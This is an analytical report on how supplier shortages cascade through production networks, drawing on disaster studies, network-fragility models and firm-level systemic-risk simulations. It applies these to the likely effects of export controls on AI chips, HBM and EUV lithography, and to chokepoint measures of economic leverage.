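Natural disasters are useful for testing these ideas because they stop some suppliers for reasons unrelated to their customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013. Each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. They linked suppliers to 2,051 customer firms using US accounting rules, which require listed firms to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. They left out pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart, since the same disaster might have hit both.

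The suppliers' sales growth fell by 3.3 to 4.5 percentage points in the three quarters after a disaster. Their customers' sales growth fell by about 2 to 3 points, even though these suppliers made up only about 2.5 percent of the customers' costs. If a customer's loss depended only on how much it spent with the supplier, a 4 percent fall in the supplier's sales would have reduced the customer's sales by about 0.1 percent. If every missing part had held up a finished product, the customer's sales would have fallen by about 4 percent. The actual loss was much closer to the second figure, which is consistent with Elliott and Jackson's short-run rule.

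The loss depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. When the supplier's industry made mostly differentiated goods, rather than standard ones such as those sold on exchanges, customers' growth fell by 5 percentage points. For other suppliers it fell by 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was in the same direction but smaller when Barrot and Sauvagnat classified suppliers by research spending or by patents. HBM and lithography machines would probably count as hard to replace on all three measures.

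The customers did not make up the lost sales later, and their share prices fell by about 1 percent. Other suppliers to the same customers also lost sales, but only when the disaster had hit a supplier that was hard to replace. Across the sample, customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales their suppliers lost.

Barrot and Sauvagnat checked whether disasters were hurting both firms directly by looking at pairs that traded in some years but not in others. A disaster at one firm affected the other only in years when the two were trading. Their data are imperfect, since they place each supplier at its headquarters and mostly omit suppliers without a large customer. The omission is less worrying because a different set of links between firms gave similar results.

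Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the March 2011 earthquake in north-east Japan using far more detailed data, a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of 750,237 Japanese firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, and their own slowdown could explain a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in national growth. Carvalho and colleagues excluded all firms in those prefectures and compared the rest by how many supply links separated them from the disaster area.

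Firms that bought from the disaster area grew 3.8 percentage points less over the next year than firms at least five links away. Those buyers' customers grew 2.8 points less, and firms four links down the chain grew 2.1 points less. The damage also spread up the chain to firms that sold to the disaster area, which grew 3.1 points less.

Carvalho and colleagues found similar effects in western Japan, which runs on a different grid frequency and had hardly any shortage of power. This suggests that power cuts did not produce the pattern, even though firms near the disaster area were more likely both to lose electricity and to trade with firms inside it. When the researchers replaced the real links between firms with random ones, the effects almost vanished.

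In a model fitted to these data, the earthquake reduced Japan's growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points. Without the supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so more than half of the damage came through those links.

These studies are good evidence that shortages spread, and in a VoxEU article Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results also apply to other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. But an export control differs from a disaster. It can stop every supplier in a country at once, and it can last for years. However, buyers often see it coming. Chinese firms have had since 2022 to build up stocks and look for alternatives, whereas earthquakes come without warning.

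### Why a year looks different from a quarter

Two inputs are complements if a buyer who gets less of one also buys less of the other, as a baker without yeast stops buying flour. They are substitutes if the buyer replaces one with more of the other. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, inputs are substitutes when the elasticity between them is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. They estimate an elasticity of 1.18 between inputs from different firms, which makes these inputs weak substitutes over a year. The elasticity between bought-in inputs and a firm's own labour and equipment is 0.60, so more workers are a poor replacement for missing parts.

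In Barrot and Sauvagnat's quarterly data, by contrast, a customer's other suppliers also lost sales when one supplier failed, and a model fits these results only if inputs are strong complements. Elliott and Jackson attribute the difference to how much time has passed. In the first months, the remaining suppliers can't expand and the customer needs less of everything else, so its purchases of all inputs fall. Later, prices change, other firms expand and the customer redesigns its product, so it buys more from some suppliers to replace what it lost from others.

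This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The studies cover different countries and kinds of firm, and the customer firms in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study lost most three and four quarters after the disaster, which is not the very short run. Carvalho and colleagues also assume that every input is equally easy to replace. Their estimate of 1.18 is an average across the Japanese economy, covering packaging and cleaning services as well as specialised parts, so it would be a poor estimate for EUV machines. Their results also show that customers with some limited ability to substitute inputs over a year can still lose nearly four percentage points of growth.

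### Small losses of reliability across many links

A disaster knocks out a few suppliers completely, but an export rule can also make thousands of deliveries slightly less certain, because one shipment waits for a licence and another loses its bank loan. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) models this kind of widespread shock and finds that a very small one can cause production to collapse.

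In their model, each product needs m different inputs, and a firm has n possible suppliers for each. Any link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. A firm can produce if, for every input, at least one working link leads to a supplier that can itself produce. In a long supply chain, the share of firms able to produce, r, must satisfy:

r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

A supplier delivers only if it is producing and its link to the firm works, which has probability xr. All n suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs at least one delivery of each of its m inputs, so it can produce with probability (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

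Take two inputs with two suppliers each, so m = n = 2, and write s for xr. Dividing both sides of the formula by s gives:

1/x = s(2 − s)²

For s between 0 and 1, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 32/27 at s = 2/3. If x is less than 27/32, or about 0.84, then 1/x is above that maximum, so no positive value of s solves the equation and the only solution is r = 0. When x is exactly 27/32, r is 64/81, or about 0.79, so even a tiny fall in x below that point takes the share of working firms from 79 percent to zero.

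The collapse happens because each failure makes the next stage less reliable, and below the threshold the decline never levels off. This happens only if firms need at least two inputs that they can get only through established relationships. With one such input and two suppliers, output falls smoothly as x falls, reaching zero at x = 0.5. Output also doesn't collapse if firms can buy from any working supplier. In that case, about 95 percent of firms could produce at x = 0.84.

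### Why firms may stop near the edge

Firms can make their supply relationships more reliable by visiting suppliers, checking unusual orders or keeping a spare supplier ready. Each firm pays for this itself, but its customers and their customers also benefit from its reliability. It has no reason to count their gains, so it invests less than would be best for the whole economy.

Elliott and colleagues show that this can leave the network at the threshold. If production is very profitable compared with the cost of maintaining links, firms invest enough to stay well above it, and if production is too unprofitable, they don't invest at all. Across a range of profitability in between, x settles almost exactly at the critical value. When investment slips there, output drops sharply, and the firms still producing face less competition and earn more. That gives them a reason to invest in their links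 again, but only enough to return to the threshold. A planner who cared about total output would never stop there, because a little more investment would raise output enormously.

The proof covers products with at least three inputs, and numerical calculations suggest that the result holds for two. The result also holds if firms know that a shock might come, provided its probability is not too high. A single weak product endangers every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, because they all fail when it does.

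### Could export controls push the chip industry over the edge?

Elliott and colleagues mention uncertainty about new trade regulations and a small tightening of credit as possible triggers. The November 2026 rule brought both. Sellers of Nvidia chips refused customers the rule would have let them supply, and banks paused loans. Each reaction lowers x for some links, including links to customers outside China.

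Their paper is theoretical and has no estimates of x, m or n for chips, so it doesn't show where the industry sits on the curve. The sudden collapse also depends on the assumption that chains are extremely long, with specialised suppliers needing specialised suppliers of their own at stage after stage. The table shows the share of firms able to produce, again with two inputs and two suppliers for each. It applies the formula one stage at a time, starting from firms that can buy everything they need off the shelf.

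| Probability that a link works | After 5 stages | After 15 stages | With no limit on stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 81% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | Under 1% | 0% |

With five stages, losses grow faster as links weaken, but output does not drop abruptly at 0.84. Lowering x from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces output by 7 percentage points, and lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces output by another 16. With 15 stages, the loss is catastrophic if x falls to 0.80, but not if it falls just below the threshold. The path from design software to data centre has perhaps half a dozen main stages, but the machines used along the way have long supply chains too, so the true depth is hard to count.

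The chip industry also differs from the model in having a few very large firms instead of many small ones. In the model, individual firms' failures average out, but a failure at TSMC would not. Large firms can see more of the chain and gain more from keeping it working, which should make them invest more than the model's small firms do.

The threshold result requires at least two suppliers for each input, but several chip inputs have only one. If every firm needs two inputs and has a single supplier for each, a five-stage chain contains 62 links that must all work. If each link is 99 percent reliable, the final firm can produce only 54 percent of the time. Chips reach data centres far more dependably than that, so the industry's essential links must be extremely reliable, or firms must hold enough stock to cover the failures. Either would keep the industry away from the threshold in ordinary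 times.

A control on such an input takes the target's probability of legal delivery close to zero and leaves it no second supplier, so Elliott and Jackson's calculation of lost output is the more useful guide for the target. The threshold model is more relevant to everyone else, whose deliveries become only a little less reliable.

The loss of one input looks unlikely to cause a sudden worldwide collapse, because there are few specialised stages and the main firms have a lot at stake. Steadily worsening losses are a more realistic danger, especially if several governments restrict the same links. Measuring that danger requires records of which firms supply which others and how many alternatives each firm has.

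## Simulating a cut-off firm by firm

Hungary has records of this kind because firms there pay value added tax on sales to one another, and the amount of tax reveals the value of each sale. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used the 2017 records to map 91,595 firms and estimate how much of the country's production would stop if any one of them closed. The paper calls this measure the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI).

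### How the index works

The calculation closes one firm and follows the damage to its customers and suppliers:

1. Set the firm's output and purchases to zero.
2. Cut its customers' output according to how badly they need the missing product, then do the same for their customers, and so on down the chain.
3. Starting again from the original closure, cut its suppliers' output in proportion to the sales they lose, then their suppliers' output, and so on up the chain.
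4. Stop when no firm's output changes any more, and give each firm the lower of its two results.
5. Add up the lost output, weighting each firm by its share of all sales.

As a formula:

ESRI of the closed firm = sum over all firms j of (sales of j ÷ total sales) × (1 − h_j)

Here h_j is the share of its normal output that firm j still produces at the end.

In a hypothetical economy with total sales of 100, an accelerator maker sells 50. It buys 10 of memory from one firm and 10 of circuit boards from another, and neither supplier has other customers. A wafer supplier also sells 10, half of it to the memory maker, and unrelated firms sell the remaining 20. If the memory maker closes, it loses its 10 in sales, the wafer supplier loses 5, and the accelerator maker, which can't work without memory, loses all 50, so the memory maker's ESRI is 65 percent.

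In reality, the board maker would also lose its only customer, raising the loss to 75. The index omits this additional loss because it traces shortages and lost orders separately, a limitation that Diem and colleagues acknowledge.

The result also depends on whether the model treats memory as essential. The index applies Elliott and Jackson's short-run rule, in which the scarcest input limits output, only to essential inputs. Losing a non-essential input reduces output in proportion to that input's share of what the firm buys. In *ESRIcascade.jl*, Devetak and Klimek (2026) describe nails as essential for a carpenter and cafeteria food as non-essential for a factory. If memory were non-essential in the example above, the accelerator maker would lose half its inputs and therefore half its output, and the memory maker's ESRI would fall to 40 percent.

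Diem and colleagues had no data on which inputs each firm could do without, so they sorted inputs by industry. They counted goods but not services as essential for factories and other physical producers, and no inputs as essential for shops and service companies. A cloud company would be a service company, so the model would treat even its accelerators as non-essential. The researchers also assumed that suppliers with a small market share are easier to replace.

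### A few firms with very high risk

In Hungary, 32 firms had an ESRI of about 23 percent each, while 99.8 percent of all firms had one below 1 percent. About two thirds of the 32 depended so heavily on one another that if one failed, the rest followed, so their scores were nearly equal. The others supplied that group, and some were small, so size was a poor predictor of whether a firm was among the riskiest.

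This group also changed quickly. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, 12 had left the group a year later and 12 others had replaced them. A government that wanted to protect its critical firms would have to update its list of them often.

In *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (2024), Fessina, Cimini and colleagues applied the index to Ecuador, where the ten riskiest firms had values of 40 to 50 percent. They also tested how well less detailed data could replace the real network. A model given data on how much each firm bought from each industry, but not from which suppliers, correctly identified seven of the ten.

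Industry totals are much less useful. Diem and colleagues compared three shocks that each removed 18 percent of Hungary's electronic components industry. One cut all 69 firms equally, another closed a single firm, and the third cut a different firm by 59 percent. The damage to other industries differed greatly because the firms had different suppliers and customers. Two firms picked at random from this industry had a 56 percent chance of having no supplying industry in common.

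The index would need changes before it could measure a chip cut-off. The Hungarian data leave out imports, which an export control restricts. The model also cuts deliveries to all customers by the same percentage, as Elliott and Jackson's short-run rule does. It weights firms by sales, but a government trying to slow AI development cares more about lost computing power. Devetak and Klimek's software can already close firms partially and weight them by other measures, such as number of workers, so the lack of data is the harder problem.

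### How the choice of substitutes changes the result

Diem and colleagues found that 66 firms had an ESRI of about 42 percent when every input was treated as essential. When they treated every input in the same network as non-essential, losses were far smaller and the group of very risky firms disappeared. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) makes this assumption adjustable, with a parameter that at one extreme lets inputs replace one another perfectly.

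In *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026) tested how the substitution rule affects the global car industry. Their network has about 77,000 firms and 197,000 supply links. A firm that loses a supplier contacts up to three possible replacements a week, for as long as its stocks would last. A replacement accepts only if it has spare capacity. If the search fails, the firm can drop out of the network, and its customers then have to search too.

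The study compares two rules for which firms can replace a failed supplier. The older rule accepts any firm that shares at least one product with that supplier. The new rule requires a replacement to offer something similar to the specific product the customer lost, judged by the similarity of product names. For example, Bosch's Korean subsidiary has 101 products, but its recorded deliveries to Beijing Hyundai are engine control units and on-board diagnostics. Under the older rule, a firm that made only door modules could replace Bosch.

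A typical lost product had about 31,000 possible suppliers under the older rule and 830 under the new one. When a well-connected supplier closed, an average of 3.4 other firms dropped out under the older rule and 16.1 under the new one, a ratio of 4.8. In other versions of the test, the ratio was as low as 4.2. A closure was only slightly more likely to spread under the new rule, but when it did, it spread much further. Most of the difference came from the few products with hardly any alternative suppliers.

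The ratio is uncertain because the database records the product delivered for only 6.3 percent of its links. For the rest, Rolf and colleagues chose a product at random from the supplier's range, then repeated the test with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Firms lost, older rule | Firms lost, new rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 3.4 | 16.1 | 4.8 |
| Missing links carry products with more substitutes | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
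| Missing links carry products with fewer substitutes | 2.9 | 51.8 | 17.6 |
| Missing links carry products with fewer substitutes still | 3.2 | 56.7 | 17.7 |
| Loosest test of product similarity | 3.4 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Strictest test of product similarity | 3.4 | 42.8 | 12.7 |

To check the main version, the researchers took the links whose products were known, hid those products and filled them in again. The random choices made products look easier to replace than they were, and the version with a ratio of 17.6 fitted best. However, nearly all the known links lead to firms at the end of the chain, mostly carmakers, so they may not represent the other links. The new rule gave larger cascades in every version, but the size of the effect could be almost anywhere in the range.

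Rolf and colleagues cite a similar result for Japan, where defining inputs by product instead of by industry raised the simulated share of inactive firms from about 11 to 23 percent. No one has checked either rule against a large set of real supplier changes.

A loose substitution rule is likely to be most misleading for the products that compute controls target. A model in which buyers of EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory have hundreds of alternatives would badly underestimate the damage. Firms are also more likely to lose several suppliers at once when the first failures are all in one country, as they would be under an export control. In a scenario based on the 2011 Japanese earthquake, 34 percent of the firms that dropped out had lost two or more suppliers, compared with 21 percent when the first failures were scattered at random.

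The simulation probably overstates losses late in the year, because firms that drop out never return. Some simulated firms also fail as soon as they run out of suppliers to ask, even if they still have stock.

### Reducing risk by changing suppliers

If the pattern of links affects the damage, firms might reduce the damage by trading with different partners. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2025) tested this on parts of the Hungarian and Ecuadorian networks with about 1,000 firms each. Its program picks two supply links between the same pair of industries, swaps the suppliers and recalculates the average ESRI. It keeps every swap that lowers the average and occasionally one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre solution.

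Swapping suppliers lowered the average ESRI by 16 percent in Hungarian food production, 33 percent in the Hungarian car industry and 50 percent in Ecuadorian soft drinks. Each firm kept the same amount of each input, and its total output stayed within 20 percent of the original. Random swaps did not lower the risk consistently, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. Zelbi and colleagues say the changes needed are comparable to a year of normal turnover, in which about 55 percent of supply links disappear.

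This is encouraging for ordinary industries but less so for AI chips. Zelbi and colleagues assume that firms in the same industry can replace one another, and they deliberately chose parts of the economy with several similar firms. They found smaller reductions where a handful of firms carried most of the risk. A chipmaker can't replace ASML, because no other firm sells EUV machines. Zelbi and colleagues also did not estimate what the changes would cost.

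### Simulations of export controls

Most simulations of export controls and chip trade model countries instead of firms. Some also use a rule that suits power grids better than trade. In Crucitti, Latora and Marchiori's *A model for cascading failures in complex networks*, each node can handle a limited load. When one fails, its load moves to other nodes and may overload them, as when a power line breaks and too much current flows through neighbouring lines. *The potential for cascading failures in the international trade network* applies this idea to countries, passing a failed country's trade to its partners.

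The preprint *Interdependent cascade failure of trade and technology innovation networks* uses an overload model to study American export controls from 2011 to 2022. Its nodes are countries, linked in one network by trade in parts for electronic and communication devices and in another by cooperation on patents. The model starts with American restrictions on exporting these goods as the initial shock. The trade network was more fragile than the patent network, and the countries most likely to fail from overload were small, well-connected ones, particularly in Africa, Oceania and Central America. Innovation capacity fell most in smaller countries such as Zimbabwe, Palestine and Tajikistan.

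The overload rule probably explains much of this. Suppose every country can handle 20 percent more trade than usual. A country that normally trades $1 billion fails if a collapsing partner shifts more than $200 million of trade onto it, whereas a country that trades $500 billion can take on another $100 billion. Small countries with large partners would therefore tend to fail first, whatever goods they traded. Lowering the assumed capacity made the preprint's networks much more vulnerable, while raising it made little difference.

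A country that loses a supplier has too few goods. If Nvidia stops selling to China, some of its customers will turn to Huawei. Huawei may then have a longer waiting list and charge higher prices, but it won't collapse from the extra orders. Yang, Scoglio and Gruenbacher (2019), in *Robustness of supply chain networks against underload cascading failures*, point out that firms in supply chains usually fail because they have too little business to cover their costs.

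Their own model closes a firm when its sales fall below a minimum. In one version, some firms needed 70 percent of their normal sales to survive, and the whole network collapsed once demand fell by more than 30 percent. The assumed minimum therefore set the point of collapse. Letting firms use spare stock and find new partners made the collapse smaller. The minimum-sales rule is more realistic for trade, but someone still has to measure the numbers its results depend on.

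Other studies remove whole countries without reassigning their trade. *Analysis of the structure and robustness of the global semiconductor trade network* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed countries either at random or in order of how much they traded, and counted the network as collapsed when less than 10 percent of its trade was left. The network withstood random removals but collapsed quickly when the largest traders were removed first. That result follows almost directly from the method, because a few economies account for most of the trade and no other country replaces them in the simulation. Trade in finished components was more robust than trade in materials or equipment, but the components category includes ordinary parts such as capacitors and diodes.

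NSDPI, a national security research institute at the University of Virginia, studied trade in 18 materials used to make electronics. Its four-paper series, *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), treats countries as nodes and trade in each material as links. For many of the materials, removing the most connected 10 percent of countries broke the network into separate pieces. Like the collapse in Li and colleagues' study, this result measures how concentrated trade is. It doesn't estimate how much production would stop or how soon other suppliers could expand.

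In the June paper, NSDPI ranked countries by the shock that their removal would cause, and found that the United States and China both depend heavily on Brazil as a supplier. In July, it used a method that looks for dominant exporters with unusual trade patterns. This method picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan, but NSDPI acknowledged that it gave too little weight to China, which is a serious weakness because China dominates rare earth exports. The studies may help identify risky materials, but they don't model a ban on finished AI chips.

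*ReflectiChain* (2026), a newer simulation of the chip industry, has ten invented firms as nodes, with about 30 links between them. Three are suppliers, two are manufacturers, two are distributors and three are retailers. Disruptions raise a firm's risk score, and once the score passes 0.3, the excess spreads to connected firms much as an infection would. The simulation is a test environment for planning with language models, so it can show how a planner handles shortages but not how much output would be lost in a real ban.

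None of these models closely matches an export control, which stops certain deliveries to certain buyers. *Comprehensive Resilience Assessment of Global Staple Food Trade Networks* comes closer by modelling India's 2022 ban on wheat exports. The model keeps India in the network but reduces its deliveries, with its main customers keeping a larger share than others. Countries short of wheat in the model then cut their own exports. The study compares the output with actual trade in 2022, the kind of check a chip model needs. But wheat is easier to study because it has its own trade code.

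### Can trade codes represent AI chips?

Customs authorities classify goods using the Harmonized System, an international list of numbered codes. Code 8542 covers electronic integrated circuits, from powerful accelerators to the chips in washing machines. In Li and colleagues' data for 2021, this code made up about 72 percent of the semiconductor trade they counted. If China's imports of accelerators stopped while its imports of cheaper chips rose, the total under this code could stay the same.

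*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the American performance limits apply under separate control numbers such as 3A090. The trade codes contain no performance figures, so a researcher can't use them to distinguish chips that need a licence from chips that don't. The codes are also too broad for chipmaking equipment, because one code covers lithography machines, etching machines and ion implanters.

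Accelerators also often cross borders inside servers, which customs authorities classify as computers. Li and colleagues' list of semiconductor goods has no code for such servers. Trade in goods doesn't include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad either. Country-level trade data can show broad dependence on Taiwan or South Korea for chips, but not how an accelerator ban would affect AI developers.

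A useful simulation would need data on which firms supply which products to which customers. The firm-level networks that Köse and colleagues built from company websites are a start. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) links about 9,700 organisations using public documents, which leave out private deals. Even with a complete map, a simulation would need an estimate of how long each buyer would take to replace each of its suppliers.

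## Finding chokepoints and measuring the power they give

A supplier is a chokepoint only if its customers would need a long time to replace it. Replacement time is hard to observe before a cut-off, so researchers often start with things they can measure, such as a firm's market share and its number of supply-chain links.

### Links and market shares

Network researchers use a measure called betweenness centrality to look for bottlenecks. It counts how many of the shortest routes between other pairs of nodes run through a given node. Köse and colleagues calculated it for their map of chip companies. Nvidia's score has climbed steeply since 2022 and TSMC's has risen since 2020, while the scores of Intel and the British chip designer Arm have fallen.

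These trends fit the AI boom, but a high score doesn't show that a firm is hard to replace. A wholesaler that buys from 50 chipmakers and sells to 500 manufacturers may lie on 25,000 routes, yet if it closed, its customers could order from another wholesaler. The world's only mine for some mineral could score zero, because routes start there and none pass through. Centrality scores also unexpectedly fell in most regions during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, and Köse and colleagues say the reasons are unclear.

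Market shares come closer to the idea of a chokepoint. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), the economist Albert Hirschman devised an index of concentration for a 1945 book on how countries gain power through trade. Nazi Germany's pressure on its neighbours had prompted the work. The index, now called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten suppliers of equal size.

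In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the index depends heavily on which suppliers can act together. Samsung had 33 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK Hynix at 50 percent and Micron at 18 percent (the three shares sum to 101 because of rounding). The index is 0.39 if each firm decides for itself, 0.72 if South Korea decides for its two firms, and about 1 if South Korea and the United States restrict supply jointly.

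### Fishman's three tests

Even a monopolist has little power over buyers who can soon make the product themselves. A cut-off is also a poor threat if it would hurt the seller as much as the buyer. Edward Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) therefore sets three tests for a chokepoint. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Fishman directs a centre that studies how states use economic ties as weapons.

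- Dominance: one country, or a group of close allies, has a near monopoly, typically around 90 percent of the market.
- Substitution: buyers can't find a replacement in the short term.
- Asymmetry: a cut-off does substantial harm to the target and little to the controller.

American tariffs lack the market dominance that a chokepoint requires. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country that loses the American market can still sell to the rest of the world. Brazil and China exported much less to the United States in 2025 but still set annual records for total exports.

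Medical masks don't qualify as a chokepoint because other producers can replace the lost supply. At the start of 2020, the United States got about three quarters of its imported masks from China, and American shops ran out when China curbed exports. But within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

Tariffs on Canada fail the test of asymmetry because they also hurt the United States. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and can't redirect its pipelines, but Americans depend on Canadian oil, electricity and car parts. Fishman cites an estimate that a 25 percent tariff would cost about $700 per American household. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff rate was 3.1 percent.

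Asymmetry is easy to misjudge because it depends on how precisely a government can target other countries without hurting itself. Before the war in Iran began in February 2026, analysts thought Iran would not close the Strait of Hormuz because it exports its own oil through it. But Iran attacked a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles, and other countries' tankers stayed away while those carrying Iranian oil kept sailing through.

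The tests give only a yes or no answer, but a government deciding what to demand needs to know how much leverage it has. The tests also don't explain why the threshold for dominance should be near 90 percent. A formula from trade economics helps with both problems.

### Power as the gap between two situations

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure a controller's power by comparing two situations. In one, the target accepts the controller's demands and keeps access to its inputs. In the other, it refuses and loses them, but rearranges its production as well as it can:

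power = log(target's profits with the inputs) − log(target's profits without them)

Suppose a Chinese cloud company would earn 100 a year with American accelerators and 60 without. It would accept a demand only if it cost less than 40. The controller's power is log(100/60), or 0.51. If a better Chinese chip let the company earn 80 without American accelerators, the most the controller could demand would fall to 20, and its power to 0.22.

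A controller can therefore gain power by making its own products more attractive or the alternatives worse. Selling good chips cheaply does both if it discourages the target from developing its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had this in mind when he spoke of getting China "addicted" to American chips, a remark Fishman quotes.

A controller can also threaten to cut off several inputs at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of blocking both semiconductors and access to dollar finance. It concludes that the best inputs for making threats are widely used, add a lot of value for the target and have poor substitutes.

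### Why the last few percent of a market matter so much

Suppose a manufacturer buys one kind of input from several foreign countries. The standard formula for what a unit of this mixed supply costs is:

P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

Each p is one country's price, each a reflects how well that country's product suits the buyer, and σ, which must be above 1, is the elasticity of substitution between the countries' products. A country's share of the buyer's spending is its term divided by the sum of all the terms.

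If the controller and its allies have a share ω of that spending and stop selling, their terms drop out and the sum shrinks to 1 − ω of its old value. Raising that to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the rise in cost:

new cost ÷ old cost = (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

| Share the controller can withhold (ω) | σ = 6 | σ = 3 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 4.5 | 20 |
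| 99% | 2.51 | 10 | 100 |

Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods. At that value, increasing the controlled share, ω, from 85 to 95 percent raises the multiplier from 1.46 to 1.82, so replacing the lost supply costs the buyer 82 percent extra instead of 46 percent. At a σ of 2, the same change raises the multiplier from 6.7 to 20. The cost rises without limit as ω approaches 100 percent.

The formula explains why a small rival can badly damage a near monopoly. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that the United States would lose more financial power from a Chinese alternative's growth from 1 to 10 percent of the market than from similar gains later. They also say that most threats are weak because in most industries the controller's share is too small or the target can find good substitutes.

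The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the target wants at their old prices. That is reasonable for a small country over a few years, but much less so for China in the first months of a ban on HBM. A supplier that had met 5 percent of Chinese demand could not suddenly meet all of it, so the formula would underestimate the damage.

### What domestic supply does to the measure

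The multiplier covers only foreign supply. If the target also makes the input at home, the cost of the whole mix rises by less:

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − F + F(1 − ω)^((d−1)/(σ−1)))^(1/(1−d))

F is the share of the target's spending on the input that goes abroad, and d is the elasticity between domestic and foreign versions. Clayton and colleagues set d at half of σ, reasoning that domestic products replace foreign ones less well than foreign products replace each other. With σ at 6, d at 3 and a controller that can withhold 95 percent of foreign supply, the multiplier is 1.82 for a target that imports everything. It falls to 1.24 if the target makes half of what it uses, and to 1.08 if it makes 80 percent.

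Clayton and colleagues used 2019 trade data to estimate how much power the United States has over a range of countries, both alone and in a coalition that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the euro area. In both cases, they estimated less power over China than over any other country they charted, as one would expect for a large economy that makes most of what it uses.

The main estimates don't rule out chip controls hurting China, because they put every good and every service except finance into a single bundle. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can hide narrower inputs over which one country has much more control. Suppose a target imports $100 billion of machinery, of which the controller supplies $20 billion, including all $1 billion of the lithography machines. For machinery as a whole, ω is 0.2 and the multiplier at a σ of 6 is about 1.05. For lithography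 machines, ω is 1 and the target can't buy a replacement from any other country at any price.

### Damage abroad for each unit of damage at home

Clayton and colleagues' measure counts only the target's loss, so it doesn't cover Fishman's test of asymmetry. Elliott and Jackson divide the target's loss by the controller's:

power = percentage of GDP the target loses ÷ percentage of GDP the controller loses

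The controller chooses which deliveries to cut, and its power is the highest ratio of the target's loss to its own that it can achieve. Elliott and Jackson give an example with 70 workers in the controlling country and 50 in the target. The controller exports ten units of an input and holds back one, which leaves one of its own workers idle. In the target, the firms that need the input make less and order less from their other suppliers, and five workers become idle. The target loses 10 percent of its GDP and the controller loses 1.4 percent, a ratio of 7. In absolute terms, the ratio is 5. The target could cause the same disruption by refusing to buy the input, but it would suffer seven times the damage it inflicted.

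The ratio of the target's percentage loss to the controller's is high if the target's economy depends heavily on one supply chain and the controller's does not. The best input to withhold takes few workers to make at home but supports a lot of work in the target. If the ratio is below 1, the controller has to accept a larger percentage loss than it imposes, and the target may not believe the threat.

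In a network without loops, a controller that only reduces deliveries gets its best ratio by restricting a single product. The ratio stays the same as the cut grows, until some delivery stops completely. A total ban can change how shortages spread, so banning two products together may have a larger effect than the sum of banning each alone. The chip controls include total bans, so estimates based on small reductions may not apply to them.

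The ratio can also change with market conditions. TSMC's most advanced established production lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. While customers elsewhere are waiting for accelerators, Nvidia can sell them the chips it may not sell to China, so the ban costs the United States little, though it would cost more in a slump.

Elliott and Jackson measure damage in GDP, which suits a government that wants to bargain. A government that wants to deny China AI accelerators might accept a poor ratio, because losing them could slow Chinese AI development considerably while reducing China's GDP very little this year.

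### Which parts of the chip supply chain pass

The table applies Fishman's tests with China as the target.

| Input | Main suppliers' share | Dominance | No substitute soon | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Yes, with the Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, up to about 90% | Yes, with Taiwan | Mostly | Yes, while factories are full |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Yes, with South Korea | Mostly | Yes, while memory is scarce |
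| Advanced packaging | No comparable figure | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Design software | Three firms, about 75% | Borderline | Yes, for the newest chips | Probably |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, over 85% | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, while chips are scarce |

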